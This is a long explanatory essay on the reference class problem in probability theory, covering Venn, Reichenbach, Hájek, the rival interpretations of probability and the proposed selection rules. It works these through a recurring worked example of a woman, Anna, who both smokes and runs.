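# The reference class problem: which group's statistics apply to one person?

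## What is the reference class problem?

The reference class problem is the difficulty, in the theory of probability, of deciding which group's statistics to apply to an individual. Statistics describe groups, such as the share of patients who recover from an illness or the share of borrowers who default on a loan, but people usually want to know about one patient or one borrower. That person belongs to many groups at once, the groups often have different rates of the same outcome, and the figures do not show which rate to use. A reference class is a group whose rate of an outcome someone uses to judge one of its members. The share of the class that has the outcome is its base rate.

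The English logician John Venn described the problem in the nineteenth century with the case of John Smith, a man of 50. If eight in ten men of 50 live another eleven years, the statistics for that class give Smith an 80% chance of living to 61. But Smith is also English and has tuberculosis, and people with tuberculosis die at a very different rate from men in general. Insurers of the time charged them much higher premiums, if they insured them at all. Smith has countless other attributes, and each puts him in another class, so learning more about him only adds to the list of classes.

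The problem arises with rates but not with generalizations that have no exceptions. If no man with a certain cancer lives five years, then a particular man who has it won't either, and no other true generalization of this kind can contradict that. Venn made up some rates for a 30-year-old man who lives in India and has cancer: 98 in 100 men of his age survive another year, 90 in 100 residents of India do, and 20 in 100 cancer patients do. All three rates can be true together, but someone who relied on the first would expect the man to live and someone who relied on the last would expect him to die.

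Venn thought the problem mild when one class contains the other, as the class of men contains consumptive men. The smaller class resembles Smith more closely, so one keeps narrowing the class as long as the records hold enough cases. The problem is much worse when two classes only partly overlap. Suppose that nine in ten English people suffer from living in Madeira, while nine in ten consumptives benefit from it, and a consumptive Englishman is deciding whether to go. Most people would guess that the state of his lungs matters more than his birthplace, but that guess relies on medical knowledge from outside the two statistics. The statistics alone are consistent with almost all consumptive Englishmen dying there and with almost all of them recovering.

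An insurance office could charge Smith by either table and be right on average over many customers, because each table gives a true average. This would fail only if consumptive Englishmen noticed that the tariff for consumptives was cheaper and all applied as consumptives, which would change the mix of customers behind both tables. Smith has one life and one decision to make about Madeira, so he has no other cases to average over.

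### Reichenbach's advice and direct inference

The problem gets its name from Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science who defined probability as the frequency of an outcome in a long sequence of events. Reichenbach wrote in 1949 that anyone who wants a probability for a single future event must first put the event into a reference class, and that different classes will give different probabilities. He advised using "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled" (quoted in Salmon, *Statistical Explanation*, 1971). For Smith, that probably means consumptive men of about his age, if someone has counted enough of them.

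Reichenbach's advice applies to what philosophers call direct inference, which is reasoning from a known rate in a group to a credence about one of its members. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. In *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, Thorn gives the example that if 5% of dogs have fleas, and Flint is the neighbour's dog, one may in some circumstances conclude that the probability that Flint has fleas is 0.05. People constantly make such inferences when they price insurance, forecast the weather and diagnose patients.

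More specific information can overturn the conclusion. Wallmann (2017), in *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision in Direct Inference*, gives the example of Roland, a male Austrian. If 27.3% of male Austrians smoke, direct inference gives a credence of 0.273 that Roland smokes. If we then learn that Roland is 32 and that 35.7% of male Austrians of that age smoke, the credence becomes 0.357. The first statistic is still true, but it is no longer the best one to use.

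The mathematics of probability does not by itself justify moving from a group's statistic to a degree of belief about one person. Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996) observe in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* that the only necessary link between frequencies and degrees of belief is that both obey the same axioms. Someone could know that 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis and hold a credence of 0.1 that a particular jaundiced patient has it, without breaking any axiom. Most people would still find that credence unreasonable without some further fact about the patient. A theory of direct inference has to explain why, and specify which statistic to use when there are several.

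### Anna, who smokes and runs

In an invented set of records, 1,000 of 10,000 people had a certain medical event over one year. The 10,000 included 2,000 smokers, 600 of whom had the event, and 1,000 runners, 50 of whom did. Anna is one of 20 people in the records who both smoke and run. She wants to know her chance of having the event in the coming year.

| Reference class | People | Had the event | Base rate |
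|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Smokers | 2,000 | 600 | 30% |
| Runners | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Smokers who run | 20 | unknown | unknown |

Each base rate is also a conditional probability, written P(A|B) and read "the probability of A given B". It is defined as P(A and B) divided by P(B). If we pick one of the 10,000 people at random, the probability of picking a smoker who had the event is 600/10,000, or 0.06, and the probability of picking a smoker is 0.2. So P(event|smoker) is 0.06/0.2 = 0.3. Similarly, P(event|runner) is 0.05. These two probabilities do not contradict each other, because they have different conditions. The problem arises when someone asks for the probability of the event for Anna without specifying a condition.

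Anna is both a smoker and a runner, so the obvious group to look at is the 20 people who are both. The two known rates are compatible with any rate among those 20, from 0 to 100%. If none of them had the event, all 600 cases among smokers came from the other 1,980 smokers, and all 50 cases among runners came from the other 980 runners. If all 20 had it, the other smokers account for 580 cases and the other runners for 30. Either way, the totals match the table.

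Thorn states in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* that the rates in two overlapping classes place no constraint on the rate in the overlap, unless one of the two rates is 0 or 1. Running might protect smokers from most of the harm that smoking does, which would put the rate among the 20 near the runners' rate. Or hard exercise might set off the event in a smoker's body, which could put their rate well above the smokers' rate. The table is consistent with both. A compromise figure for Anna, such as 17.5% (halfway between 30% and 5%), needs a further assumption about how smoking and running combine, and the counts do not provide one.

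Reichenbach's answer to cases like this was to collect statistics on the overlap and, as Thorn reports, to form no judgment until they are in. Suppose someone checks the records and finds that 4 of the 20 had the event, a rate of 20% in the narrowest class anyone has counted. That is the complete answer to what share of these 20 people had the event last year. But Anna is asking about next year, and for that the 20 are a small sample of people who smoke and run.

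A sample of 20 says little. The Wilson method, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion, gives a 95% interval with its centre at

(p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

and extending on either side by

z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n).

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of people and z is 1.96, the value for a 95% interval. With p = 0.2 and n = 20, the centre is 0.248 and the distance to either end is 0.168, so the interval runs from about 8% to 42%. Intervals calculated this way contain the underlying rate in roughly 95 samples out of 100, provided the samples are representative. The same formula gives 28% to 32% for smokers and about 4% to 7% for runners.

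The records cover only 20 people who smoke and run. They suggest that the runners' 5% is too low for Anna, but they can't show whether her risk is closer to the 10% of the whole population or the 30% of smokers, since both lie inside the interval. Estimating a rate near 20% to within two percentage points either way would take records on roughly 1,500 people who smoke and run.

Wallmann calls this the conflict of narrowness and precision. A narrow class resembles the individual but contains few people, so chance strongly affects its observed rate. A broad class gives a steady rate, but its members differ from the individual in ways that may matter. More data on the broad class does not remove those differences. If Anna added another 100,000 smokers to the records, she could estimate the smokers' rate to within a fraction of a percentage point, but it would still be a rate for people who mostly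 do not run.

Reichenbach's advice asks for a narrow class with reliable statistics, and Salmon objects that these aims conflict. The advice does not say how much reliability to give up for a closer resemblance. Someone who thinks a count of 20 is reliable enough will tell Anna 20%. Someone who doesn't has to go back to 30% or 5%, and the advice does not say which. Narrowing the class further doesn't solve the problem. Anna's age, family history and weekly mileage are probably all relevant to her risk, but including each one shrinks the class. If the class is narrowed until it contains only Anna, its rate will be either 0 or 100%, and nobody will know which until the year is over.

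The conflict causes problems in medicine. Wallmann notes that the narrowest class with reliable statistics is often still too broad to help much with diagnosis or prediction. Doctors who want to fit treatment to the patient therefore cannot simply ignore smaller classes, even when their statistics are unreliable.

### A formal definition

The philosopher Alan Hájek gave a definition of the problem in 2007 that others have since put into formal terms. Let X be a population, and let F be a property that each member e of X either has, written F(e) = 1, or lacks, written F(e) = 0. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be subsets of X, the reference classes. An observer can draw samples from the population, and so can estimate the rate Pr[F(e) = 1 | e ∈ Sᵢ] for any class that is large enough. (The symbol ∈ means "belongs to".) The observer has no direct access to Pr[F(e) = 1 | e], the individual probability, meaning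 the probability for one particular member. The reference class problem arises for an individual e when two of the classes, Sᵢ and Sⱼ, meet these conditions:

- e belongs to both Sᵢ and Sⱼ;
- neither class lies wholly inside the other;
- the rate of F in Sᵢ differs from the rate of F in Sⱼ.

Anna's case meets all three conditions, with smokers as one class and runners as the other. The 20 people who both smoke and run belong to both classes and would be the natural group to use, but they are too few to give a good estimate. The second condition excludes the nested cases that Venn thought mild. Narrowness still conflicts with precision in those cases, but the observer at least knows which class is more specific. Neither smokers nor runners can be ranked as more specific, because neither class contains the other.

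The definition stays neutral on whether an individual probability exists. It says only that samples give no direct access to one.

The term "reference class" also appears in anthropic reasoning, the study of what people can infer from the fact that they exist as observers. There, the question is instead which observers one should count oneself among.

### Two questions about one person

Hájek distinguished two questions that are easy to confuse. The metaphysical question is whether Anna has a true individual probability that does not depend on how anyone classifies her. The epistemological question is which probability should guide her beliefs and actions, given what she knows.

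Venn and Reichenbach both leaned heavily towards answering no to the metaphysical question. Venn held that a rate gives the average for people in certain circumstances and implies nothing about John Smith in particular. On his view, two classes giving different values for Smith's life expectancy is no more puzzling than two groups having different averages. Reichenbach, in Salmon's account, said that probability applies literally only to sequences of events, and that talk about the probability of a single event is "elliptical", a shortened way of speaking about a class. On this view, "Anna's risk is 30%" is short for "30% of smokers have the event".

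Someone who thinks that the present state of Anna's body and surroundings already fixes what will happen to her may instead say that her individual probability is 0 or 1, and that any figure in between reflects ignorance. A person who believes in real chance may say that it is somewhere in between, perhaps 0.17, whether or not anyone ever finds out.

None of these answers settles what Anna should do. Suppose her doctor offers a preventive drug whose side effects make it worth taking only for people whose risk is above 15%. She should take it if she goes by the smokers' rate, but not if she goes by the runners' rate. The estimate from the count of 20 is above 15%, but its interval extends well to both sides of that threshold. She still has to decide whether to take the drug if there is no individual probability, and if there is one and it is 0.17, she cannot see it and has to work from the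 same table. Venn and Reichenbach accepted this in practice, since both gave advice on choosing a class while denying that the result was literally a probability of the single case.

Calling the number a credence, or degree of belief, doesn't solve the problem either. Anna can call 0.3 her credence, but she would still need a reason to prefer it to 0.05. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes this point about medical judgments, arguing that the real problem is to work out which objective considerations should constrain a credence, whatever one takes probability to be. Hájek likewise denies that the whole difficulty comes from defining probability as frequency, as Venn and Reichenbach both did.

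## Is it a problem only for those who define probability as frequency?

Many philosophers have treated the reference class problem as a defect, often a fatal one, in the theory that probability is frequency. Hájek argued in 2007 that the other leading interpretations of probability (accounts of what a statement like "Anna's risk is 30%" means) have the same problem. If Hájek is right, Anna can't avoid choosing between the smokers' rate and the runners' rate by adopting a different interpretation.

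### Frequencies

Actual frequentism defines the probability of an outcome as its share of the cases in some class that have really occurred. The class is part of the definition, so Anna has a probability of 0.3 as a smoker and 0.05 as a runner, and the theory doesn't define either number as her own probability. Narrowing the class to Anna alone doesn't help, since the rate in a class of one is always 0 or 1.

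Hájek's *Fifteen arguments against hypothetical frequentism* defines hypothetical frequentism as the view that A has probability p in class B just when the frequency of A would tend to p in an infinite sequence of B's. This definition still depends on a class, and the infinite sequence adds another choice, the order of the cases. If infinitely many heads and infinitely many tails alternate, the frequency of heads tends to 1/2. If the same tosses are reordered so that two heads come before each tail, it tends to 2/3. Hájek calls this dependence on order the reference sequence problem.

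The mathematician Richard von Mises dealt with the problem of order by restricting probability to what he called collectives. A collective is an endless sequence of results in which the frequency of each outcome settles to a limit, and that limit stays the same in any subsequence a gambler could pick out without seeing the results. Alternating heads and tails do not form a collective, because a gambler who bets on every second toss would see only tails.

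Von Mises accepted that this leaves individuals without probabilities. He held that the "probability of death" has meaning for a large class of insured people but none for one person. *Reviving Frequentism* (Hubert, 2020) quotes his similar remark that the probability of winning a battle has no place in the theory, just as the physicist's concept of work doesn't apply to the "work" an actor does in reciting a part. On this view, Anna has no probability of her own, so there is no puzzle about which one is hers. But an insurer still has to decide which collective to use in setting her premium.

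### Equal cases and logical relations

The classical interpretation, which goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, defines probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible cases. Cases are equally possible when we have no reason to expect one over another. Suppose a factory makes squares with sides of up to one foot, and we know nothing else about them. If equal ranges of length are equally possible, the probability that the next square has a side under half a foot is 1/2. But the squares also have areas of up to one square foot, and a side under half a foot means an area under a quarter of a square foot. If equal ranges of area are equally possible, the probability is 1/4.

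The probability depends on how we classify the cases, and the theory doesn't favour either classification. This is what Hájek means by saying that the classical view has its own variant of the reference class problem, although one could call it a different problem, since nobody here is choosing between two groups with known rates.

Rudolf Carnap, the leading defender of the logical interpretation, took probability to be a relation between a hypothesis and a body of evidence, a sort of partial entailment. The dependence on evidence is explicit, so "Smith will live to 61" has one probability relative to "Smith is 50" and another relative to "Smith is a consumptive Englishman of 50". Carnap told people to use all the evidence they have, but that is a rule about belief added to the logic.

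The evidence alone doesn't fix the number either. In a family of methods that Carnap published in 1952, the probability that the next person has the event, after s of n observed people had it, is

(s + wλ) / (n + λ).

Here w is the share of the basic possibilities in one's language that count as having the event. The parameter λ (lambda) controls how slowly the observations outweigh that starting value. It works as if one had begun with λ imaginary people, a share w of whom had the event. For the 20 people who smoke and run, 4 of whom had the event, the formula gives these results:

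| λ | Language with "event" and "no event" (w = 1/2) | Language with "mild event", "severe event" and "no event" (w = 2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 23% | 24% |
| 20 | 35% | 43% |
| Infinite | 50% | 67% |

Logic does not determine which row or column to use, and Carnap came to treat the choice of λ as a practical one. The choice matters a lot for small, narrow classes, which are the ones Anna would most like to use, but hardly at all for big ones. With λ at 20 and the two-way language, for example, the rate for the 2,000 smokers moves only from 30% to 30.2%.

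### Propensities and degrees of belief

Karl Popper proposed that a probability is a propensity, an arrangement's physical tendency to produce an outcome. He wanted to make sense of probabilities for single events, such as the decay of one atom. His view still faces the reference class problem, because we have to choose which arrangement to consider. When people toss a coin by hand, it lands heads about half the time. Hubert points out that a machine that reproduced one throw exactly would get the same face every time. A toss by that machine is an instance of both "tossing a coin" and "tossing a coin in exactly this way", and the two arrangements have different propensities.

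Some propensity theorists avoid choosing a reference class. David Miller tied propensities to the complete situation of the universe at the time, and James Fetzer tied them to a complete set of relevant conditions. Either approach would give Anna a single propensity, but she has no way of finding out what it is.

Subjectivists hold that a probability is a person's degree of belief, or credence. In Bruno de Finetti's radical version, the only requirement is that a person's credences be coherent, which means that they obey the axioms of probability, so that nobody can construct a set of bets on which the person is certain to lose. Anna then needs no reference class and can have any credence from 0 to 1 that is coherent with her others. Most subjectivists add further rules, and Hájek argues that these rules bring the reference class problem back.

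One such rule is to match credences to known frequencies. This immediately raises the question of which class's frequency to match.

Another is the Principal Principle of the philosopher David Lewis. It requires that

C(A | the chance of A is x, and E) = x,

where C is a reasonable initial credence function and E is any evidence that bears on A only by way of its chance. If Anna knew that her objective chance was 0.17, she should have a credence of 0.17. But the principle needs a theory of chance to supply the number. If chances are frequencies or propensities of a kind of arrangement, they bring their classes with them. Lewis himself thought that the chance of an event at a given time depends on the whole history of the world up to then, together with the laws of nature. That makes it unique but hides it from Anna, who would have to spread her credence over the possible chances and would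 need her statistics to do it.

A person can also defer to an expert. Anna might adopt her cardiologist's credence, but a sports physician may have a different one, and she has to choose between them. The experts also have to base their credences on something. Jonathan Fuller has proposed that doctors treat medical probabilities as credences about individual patients, partly to avoid difficulties of this kind. Devanesan (2023) replied in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* that the doctor still has to choose what should constrain the credence.

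### Are the accounts that escape really theories?

Hájek accepts that some accounts escape the problem, including de Finetti's and some versions of the propensity view. He calls them "no-theory theories" because they leave unclear why anyone should use probabilities to guide belief and action. This criticism seems fair when applied to a propensity that depends on the state of the whole universe. Anna could be certain that she has such a propensity and still have no idea whether to take the preventive drug.

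It is less fair to de Finetti, who did explain how people learn from frequencies. Suppose someone regards a series of cases as exchangeable, meaning that their credences depend on how many cases had each outcome, not on which ones did. De Finetti proved a theorem implying that, as observations accumulate, a coherent person's credence about the next case will approach the observed frequency, unless they had ruled that frequency out in advance. This explains why people with similar judgments and plenty of shared data would end up with similar credences.

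But the theorem starts from a judgment about which cases are exchangeable, and that judgment raises the reference class problem again. If Anna regards herself as exchangeable with the other smokers, 2,000 records will pull her credence close to 0.3, whereas 1,000 records will pull it close to 0.05 if she regards herself as exchangeable with the other runners. Coherence requires her to give up at least one of these judgments but doesn't determine which. De Finetti wouldn't have seen this as a gap, because he denied that there was any objective probability for her judgment to get right. Under his theory of learning, Anna may choose 0.3 or 0.05, or reject both comparisons and choose 0.99.

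### Taking conditional probability as basic

Hájek's own answer to the metaphysical question is that a probability is always the probability of an event given some condition. Anna has one probability of the event given that she smokes and another given that she runs, but she has no unconditional probability of it.

On Hájek's view, "What is Anna's probability?" is an incomplete question, just as "How fast is a passenger moving?" is incomplete until someone specifies what the motion is relative to. A passenger sitting on a train may be moving at 100 km/h relative to the track and not moving relative to the seat, and neither figure is the passenger's real speed.

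Textbooks start with unconditional probabilities and define P(A|B) as P(A and B) divided by P(B). Hájek wants to start with P(A|B) instead, as Popper and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi had done in their axioms. Some reasons for doing so are unrelated to reference classes. For example, if someone picks a point at random on the surface of a perfectly spherical Earth, the probability that it lies in the western hemisphere, given that it lies on the equator, ought to be 1/2. But the equator has no area, so the textbook formula gives 0/0.

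Hájek concedes that the epistemological question remains. Anna can accept that both of her conditional probabilities are correct and still not know which to act on. The analogy with motion fails here because a physicist can calculate in any frame of reference and get the same answer about whether two trains will collide, while Anna's two probabilities support opposite decisions about the preventive drug.

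### Probabilities as predictions

Three more recent accounts claim to remove the problem, or at least the metaphysical half of it. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, states that it "is not actually a problem". On this account, every probability is the output of a prediction method. Someone picks a few features of a situation and puts them into a model, which can be anything from a weather simulation to a table of past rates. When Angelina Jolie's doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, they presumably described her as a woman with a certain genetic mutation and looked up the rate. Höltgen thinks that there is no true figure behind the 87%, but that it was right to call it her own risk, provided everyone understands that it depends on the method.

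Höltgen also thinks that Hájek's conditional probabilities are not conditional enough, because naming the class does not fix the number. For example, two mortality tables can give different rates for consumptive Englishmen aged 50. A frequentist could reply that the tables are two estimates of one rate, or that they cover different populations and the condition was too vague. That reply works for tables but is harder to make for a complicated model that never looks up a rate for a class.

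Höltgen chooses between methods by asking whether their predictions are calibrated on the sets of cases one cares about, meaning that the predictions for a set add up to the number of events in it. (Calibration more often refers to sets of cases that all received the same prediction.) In Anna's records, predictions of 0.3 for each of the 2,000 smokers add up to 600, and predictions of 0.05 for each runner add up to 50. Both totals match the number of events in those groups. Among the 20 people who both smoke and run, 4 had the event, but predictions of 0.3 add up to 6 and predictions of 0.05 add up to 1.

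Calibration on a set is useful when the same things are at stake in every case. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes 1 unit of inconvenience and getting wet without one causes 3. Taking the umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 25% then minimizes the expected inconvenience. If the forecasts are calibrated on the days above 25% and also on the days below, the total inconvenience over the year will be exactly what they implied, because it depends only on the number of wet days in each set.

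This answers the epistemological question for an insurer or a large clinic, which should use a method calibrated on groups of people for whom the stakes are the same. A good record is some evidence that a method will stay calibrated, as long as new cases resemble the old ones. Höltgen calculates that if a method's predictions are too high by 0.2 on average across a population, at most about 10% of samples of 200 cases would make the error look smaller than 0.05. For samples of 500, the figure is at most about 0.4%.

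Anna gets much less from calibration, because she is making one decision. She could ask for calibration on more and more sets, but a method calibrated on every set would have to predict each person's outcome perfectly. Höltgen grants that someone who faces only a few serious choices, such as a treatment for breast cancer, can't expect calibration, but suggests that a good record still gives some reason, perhaps a small one, to trust a single prediction. But both of Anna's figures have a good record, one among smokers and the other among runners, so this doesn't help her choose between them.

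### Probabilities as properties of experiments

In *A unified interpretation of probability*, Vervoort (2026) returns to von Mises and considers the reference class problem "solved immediately". On this view, a probability belongs to an experiment that people could repeat many times under well-defined conditions, and it exists only if the frequencies stabilize, within some stated precision, as the repetitions increase. The conditions cover the object, whatever starts the process, and whatever registers the result.

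The requirement resolves several old puzzles. In the nineteenth century, Joseph Bertrand asked for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of the equilateral triangle inside it, and found apparently good arguments for 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4. Vervoort answers that each figure belongs to a different physical procedure for drawing a chord, and that Bertrand had not specified one. Hájek imagined someone tossing a coin on a train going back and forth, with results that run HHTHHT in order of time but HTHTHT from west to east. Vervoort allows only the order of time, or a random draw from the series, because probabilities belong to real series of trials.

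The same reasoning applies when two people seem to assign different probabilities to one event. Bob is at a bus stop where one bus comes every hour, and puts the probability of a bus in the next five minutes at 5/60. Alice can see the whole city from a tower and puts it close to 1. On Vervoort's account, both are right, because watching from the street and watching from a tower are different experiments.

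This position is close to Hájek's, and Vervoort also treats conditional probability as basic. The position answers the metaphysical question by denying that single cases have probabilities, but it doesn't answer the epistemological one. Bob would obviously prefer Alice's view if he could borrow it, because it contains all the information in his, but neither of Anna's two classes contains all the information in the other. She also can't choose by asking which frequency is stable. Vervoort counts conditions as identical if repeating them yields a stable distribution, and the rates among smokers and among runners could both be stable.

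They might also both fail the test. Vervoort doubts that complex human systems have stable frequencies. The number of patients on a hospital ward varies from day to day, but a new vaccine can change the whole pattern while the data are still being collected. Vervoort calls the resulting figures "quasi-probabilities" and allows that a hospital manager might use them to plan staffing. If Anna's 30% and 5% are quasi-probabilities, they aren't strictly probabilities even for the groups, and she still has to choose between them.

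### Typical frequencies

Hubert tries to rescue frequentism by grounding it in physics. In a deterministic world, the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe determine the result of every coin toss. Hubert calls a pattern typical if almost all the initial states that physics allows would produce it. It is typical for ice cubes to melt in a warm room, although a few arrangements of molecules would keep them frozen. It is also typical for a long series of coin tosses to come up heads about half the time. For example, the statistician John Kerrich recorded 5,067 heads in 10,000 tosses.

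Hubert then defines probability as a typical long-run frequency. An outcome has probability p if one could in principle repeat the process that produces it forever, with uncorrelated results, and if for every margin ε > 0

m(|f − p| < ε) → 1 as N → ∞.

Here f is the frequency of the outcome in N repetitions, and m is the share of possible initial states of the universe for which the bracketed statement holds. The measure m only has to distinguish sets containing almost all of these states from sets containing almost none.

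This lets Hubert answer an objection that de Finetti made to von Mises in 1937. Von Mises had compared the gap between limiting and observed frequencies to the gap between any ideal theory and messy data. De Finetti replied that other theories would predict exactly if they were exactly true, whereas probability theory itself allows every possible frequency, including a million heads in a row. Hubert agrees, and explains that such exceptional frequencies would occur in universes with atypical initial states.

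Hubert claims that typicality solves the metaphysical reference class problem. The laws of physics determine how a finite series of cases would continue, so nobody has to choose an infinite class to put it in. The cases are ordered in time. Even observers in relative motion agree on the order of successive tosses of one coin, because relativity allows them to disagree only about events too far apart for light to travel from one to the other.

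The solution works once someone has specified a series. Anna belongs to a series of smokers and a series of runners, and under the laws of physics, the frequency in each would approach its own limit. Even for the coin, the answer depends on how much the tosses can vary and still count as the same process, since the frequency is 100% with the perfect tossing machine and 50% with a human hand.

On the epistemological question, Hubert admits that calculating such frequencies from physics is usually impossible in practice, since physicists cannot even solve exactly for the motion of three bodies under gravity. People may then have to rely on incomplete past observations. Hubert doesn't try to assign physical probabilities to single cases and leaves them to subjective belief, where Anna would need another rule to choose between 0.3 and 0.05.

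## Can a rule pick out the right class?

Anna needs a figure to act on, whatever she takes probability to be. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed rules that use the available statistics to select one class for her or to calculate a single number or an interval. When applied to her records, the rules that produce a single number give results from about 2% to about 30%.

### Why prefer the narrowest class?

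Most writers on direct inference prefer the narrower of two nested classes, usually because it seems obvious. Thorn, in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, supplies an argument from accuracy. Suppose a forecaster gives the same probability q to everyone in a class, and a share r of them turn out to have the event. The forecaster's Brier score, which is the average squared difference between predictions and outcomes, is

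r(1 − r) + (q − r)².

Lower scores are better, and the score is lowest when q equals r. Assigning the 2,000 smokers the population's 10% rate scores 0.25, while assigning them their own 30% rate scores 0.21. Dividing a class further and giving each part its own rate never worsens the score. Thorn proves that this holds for every proper scoring rule, meaning every measure of accuracy under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe.

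The proof assumes that the forecaster makes a prediction for every member of the class, gives the same number to people who look the same, and knows the rate among those same people. Anna is asking about next year, so she doesn't know that rate. If p is the true long-run rate for people who smoke and run, using an observed rate from 20 of them adds p(1 − p)/20 to the expected score, because of sampling error. Using the smokers' 30% instead adds (0.3 − p)². If p is 25%, the narrow class adds 0.009 and the broad class adds 0.003, so the broad class predicts better. The narrow class predicts better only if p is at least roughly ten percentage points from 30%. So whether the narrow statistics are "reliable" enough to use depends partly on the rate Anna is trying to find out.

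Thorn suggests filling such gaps by estimating the narrow class's rate from the broad one. In Thorn's example, 25 of the 100 soldiers in a company are non-commissioned officers (NCOs). Bill belongs to its ten-member command unit, which has either two or three NCOs, so the unit's rate is either 20% or 30%. Thorn counts how many of the ten-member groups that could be formed from the company have two NCOs and how many have three, then weights the two rates by those counts. The weighted average gives Bill a probability of about 25% of being an NCO.

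This method can go badly wrong. If the unit had either two or six NCOs, the probability would fall to about 22%, even though the higher possible number has doubled, because very few random groups of ten would include six NCOs. But nobody chooses a command unit at random. In Anna's records, about 95% of all possible groups of 2,000 people have rates between 8.8% and 11.2%, while the smokers' rate is 30%. People collect statistics on smokers because they suspect that smoking matters, so real reference classes differ from each other far more than random groups do.

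The narrowest-class rule also needs a restriction on what counts as a class. The class made up of Anna and all the smokers who won't have the event is narrower than the class of smokers and includes Anna, and we know that its rate is almost exactly 0. Thorn calls such classes gerrymandered. The philosophers Henry Kyburg and John Pollock tried to exclude them by restricting classes defined with "or". Bacchus and colleagues object that some classes defined this way are useful. In their example, a doctor knows only that 2% of babies in two populations combined, one Jewish and one French-Canadian, have Tay-Sachs disease. Under such a restriction, the doctor couldn't use that figure for a baby from either population.

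Even with perfect statistics and sensible classes, the rule can't rank classes that only partly overlap. Hájek (2007) shows this in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, using Venn's example of travellers to Madeira. Comparing the classes' sizes doesn't help, because although Anna's records contain fewer runners than smokers, that doesn't make running the better guide to her risk.

### Salmon's homogeneous classes

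Wesley Salmon, whose 1971 book criticized Reichenbach's rule, proposed using the broadest homogeneous class instead. A class B is homogeneous for an outcome A if

P(A|B and C) = P(A|B)

for every attribute C that someone could use to select members without already knowing their outcomes. Without that restriction, "has the event" would itself be an attribute, and it would divide any class with mixed outcomes. Salmon took the restriction from von Mises's definition of a collective. The rule tells Anna to narrow the class only by attributes that change the rate, so she can ignore her hair colour and keep a larger sample.

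Suppose 4 of the 20 people who smoke and run had the event. Among the other smokers, 596 of 1,980 had it, or 30.1%. If running made no difference to smokers, a count of four or fewer in 20 would occur about 24% of the time, so there is little reason to divide the smokers by running. Among the other runners, 46 of 980 had the event, or 4.7%. If smoking made no difference to runners, a count of four or more in 20 would occur only about 1% of the time. So the runners are probably not a homogeneous class, but the smokers might be. Salmon's rule therefore supports using the smokers' rate of 30%.

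This gives Anna a reason to prefer one class to the other, which a comparison of sizes does not. But it supports 30% only weakly, because a sample of 20 is too small to show that running makes no difference. A count of four would also be unsurprising if the true rate among smokers who run were 15%.

Testing for running is also not enough, because a class is homogeneous only if no attribute makes a difference to the rate. If the present state of people's bodies and surroundings determines who will have the event, some attribute separates those who will from those who won't, so only classes with a rate of 0 or 100% are homogeneous. Small classes almost always fail the test. For example, if 9 of the 20 people are left-handed, the left-handers can't have a rate of exactly 20%, because that would require 1.8 cases. With enough attributes, everyone has a unique description, so any class of more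 than one person can be divided.

Salmon defined homogeneity with long-run frequencies, which removes the problem of 1.8 cases but makes homogeneity impossible to observe directly. He thought some classes were truly homogeneous, such as the atoms of a radioactive isotope. For other cases, he allowed looser standards. A class is epistemically homogeneous if nobody knows how to divide it in a relevant way, and practically homogeneous if dividing it would take measurements that people can't make. These standards make the rule usable, but the right class then depends on what people know and can measure.

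### Kyburg's rules for conflicting classes

Kyburg developed a theory, now called evidential probability, in which a probability can be an interval. Loui (1986), in *Computing Reference Classes*, describes an early computer implementation. Leaving out some technical cases, the procedure is:

1. List the classes that Anna belongs to, with an interval for each class's rate.
2. Treat two classes as disagreeing if neither interval lies inside the other.
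3. When two classes disagree, let the narrower one overrule the broader one if it lies wholly inside it.
4. Use the tightest interval whose class overrules every class that disagrees with it.

With 95% intervals, the rate is 9% to 11% in the whole population, 28% to 32% among smokers, 4% to 7% among runners, and 8% to 42% among people who both smoke and run. The population's interval fails because it conflicts with the smokers' interval and can't override it. The smokers' and runners' intervals both fail because they conflict and neither class contains the other. The interval for people who both smoke and run contains the population's and the smokers' intervals, so it conflicts only with the runners' interval, which it overrides. Anna's probability is therefore 8% to 42%.

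If nobody has counted the cases among the 20, their interval runs from 0 to 100% and can't override any other statistic. Bacchus and colleagues describe Fred, who has high cholesterol and smokes heavily. If 15% of people with high cholesterol get heart disease, Kyburg's system gives Fred a 15% probability of getting it. If Fred then learns that 9% of heavy smokers get it, his probability becomes the whole interval from 0 to 100%. Bacchus and colleagues object that Fred still needs guidance when his evidence conflicts.

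A later version by Kyburg and Choh Man Teng gives a narrower answer. Thorn reports that they use the smallest interval that covers both rates, which for Anna is 5% to 30%. This interval doesn't settle whether she should take the preventive drug, because the drug's 15% threshold lies inside it.

Kyburg and Teng's version also works up from the narrowest class, removing the broader classes that disagree with each remaining class, and then uses the tightest of the nested intervals that are left. This makes the answer very sensitive to small changes in the data. If 3 of the 20 people had the event, their interval is 5% to 36%, which eliminates the runners but not the smokers, so the answer is 28% to 32%. If only 2 of the 20 had it, their interval is 3% to 30%, which eliminates the smokers but not the runners, so the answer is 4% to 7%. One person's outcome moves Anna from one side of the drug's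 threshold to the other, because the rules depend only on whether one interval lies inside another, not on how well each value in it fits the data.

### Counting possible worlds

Bacchus, Halpern and their colleagues calculate a probability without choosing a single right class. Their random-worlds method starts with every possible way of assigning attributes to a population, each called a world. It keeps the worlds that match everything we know and gives them equal weight. Anna's probability is the value that the share of these worlds in which the event happens to her approaches as the population grows.

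Suppose we know only that Anna is one of ten smokers, three of whom have the event. There are 120 ways to choose the three. Anna is among them in 36, so her probability is 36/120, or 30%. Direct inference therefore follows from the method and doesn't have to be assumed as a separate principle.

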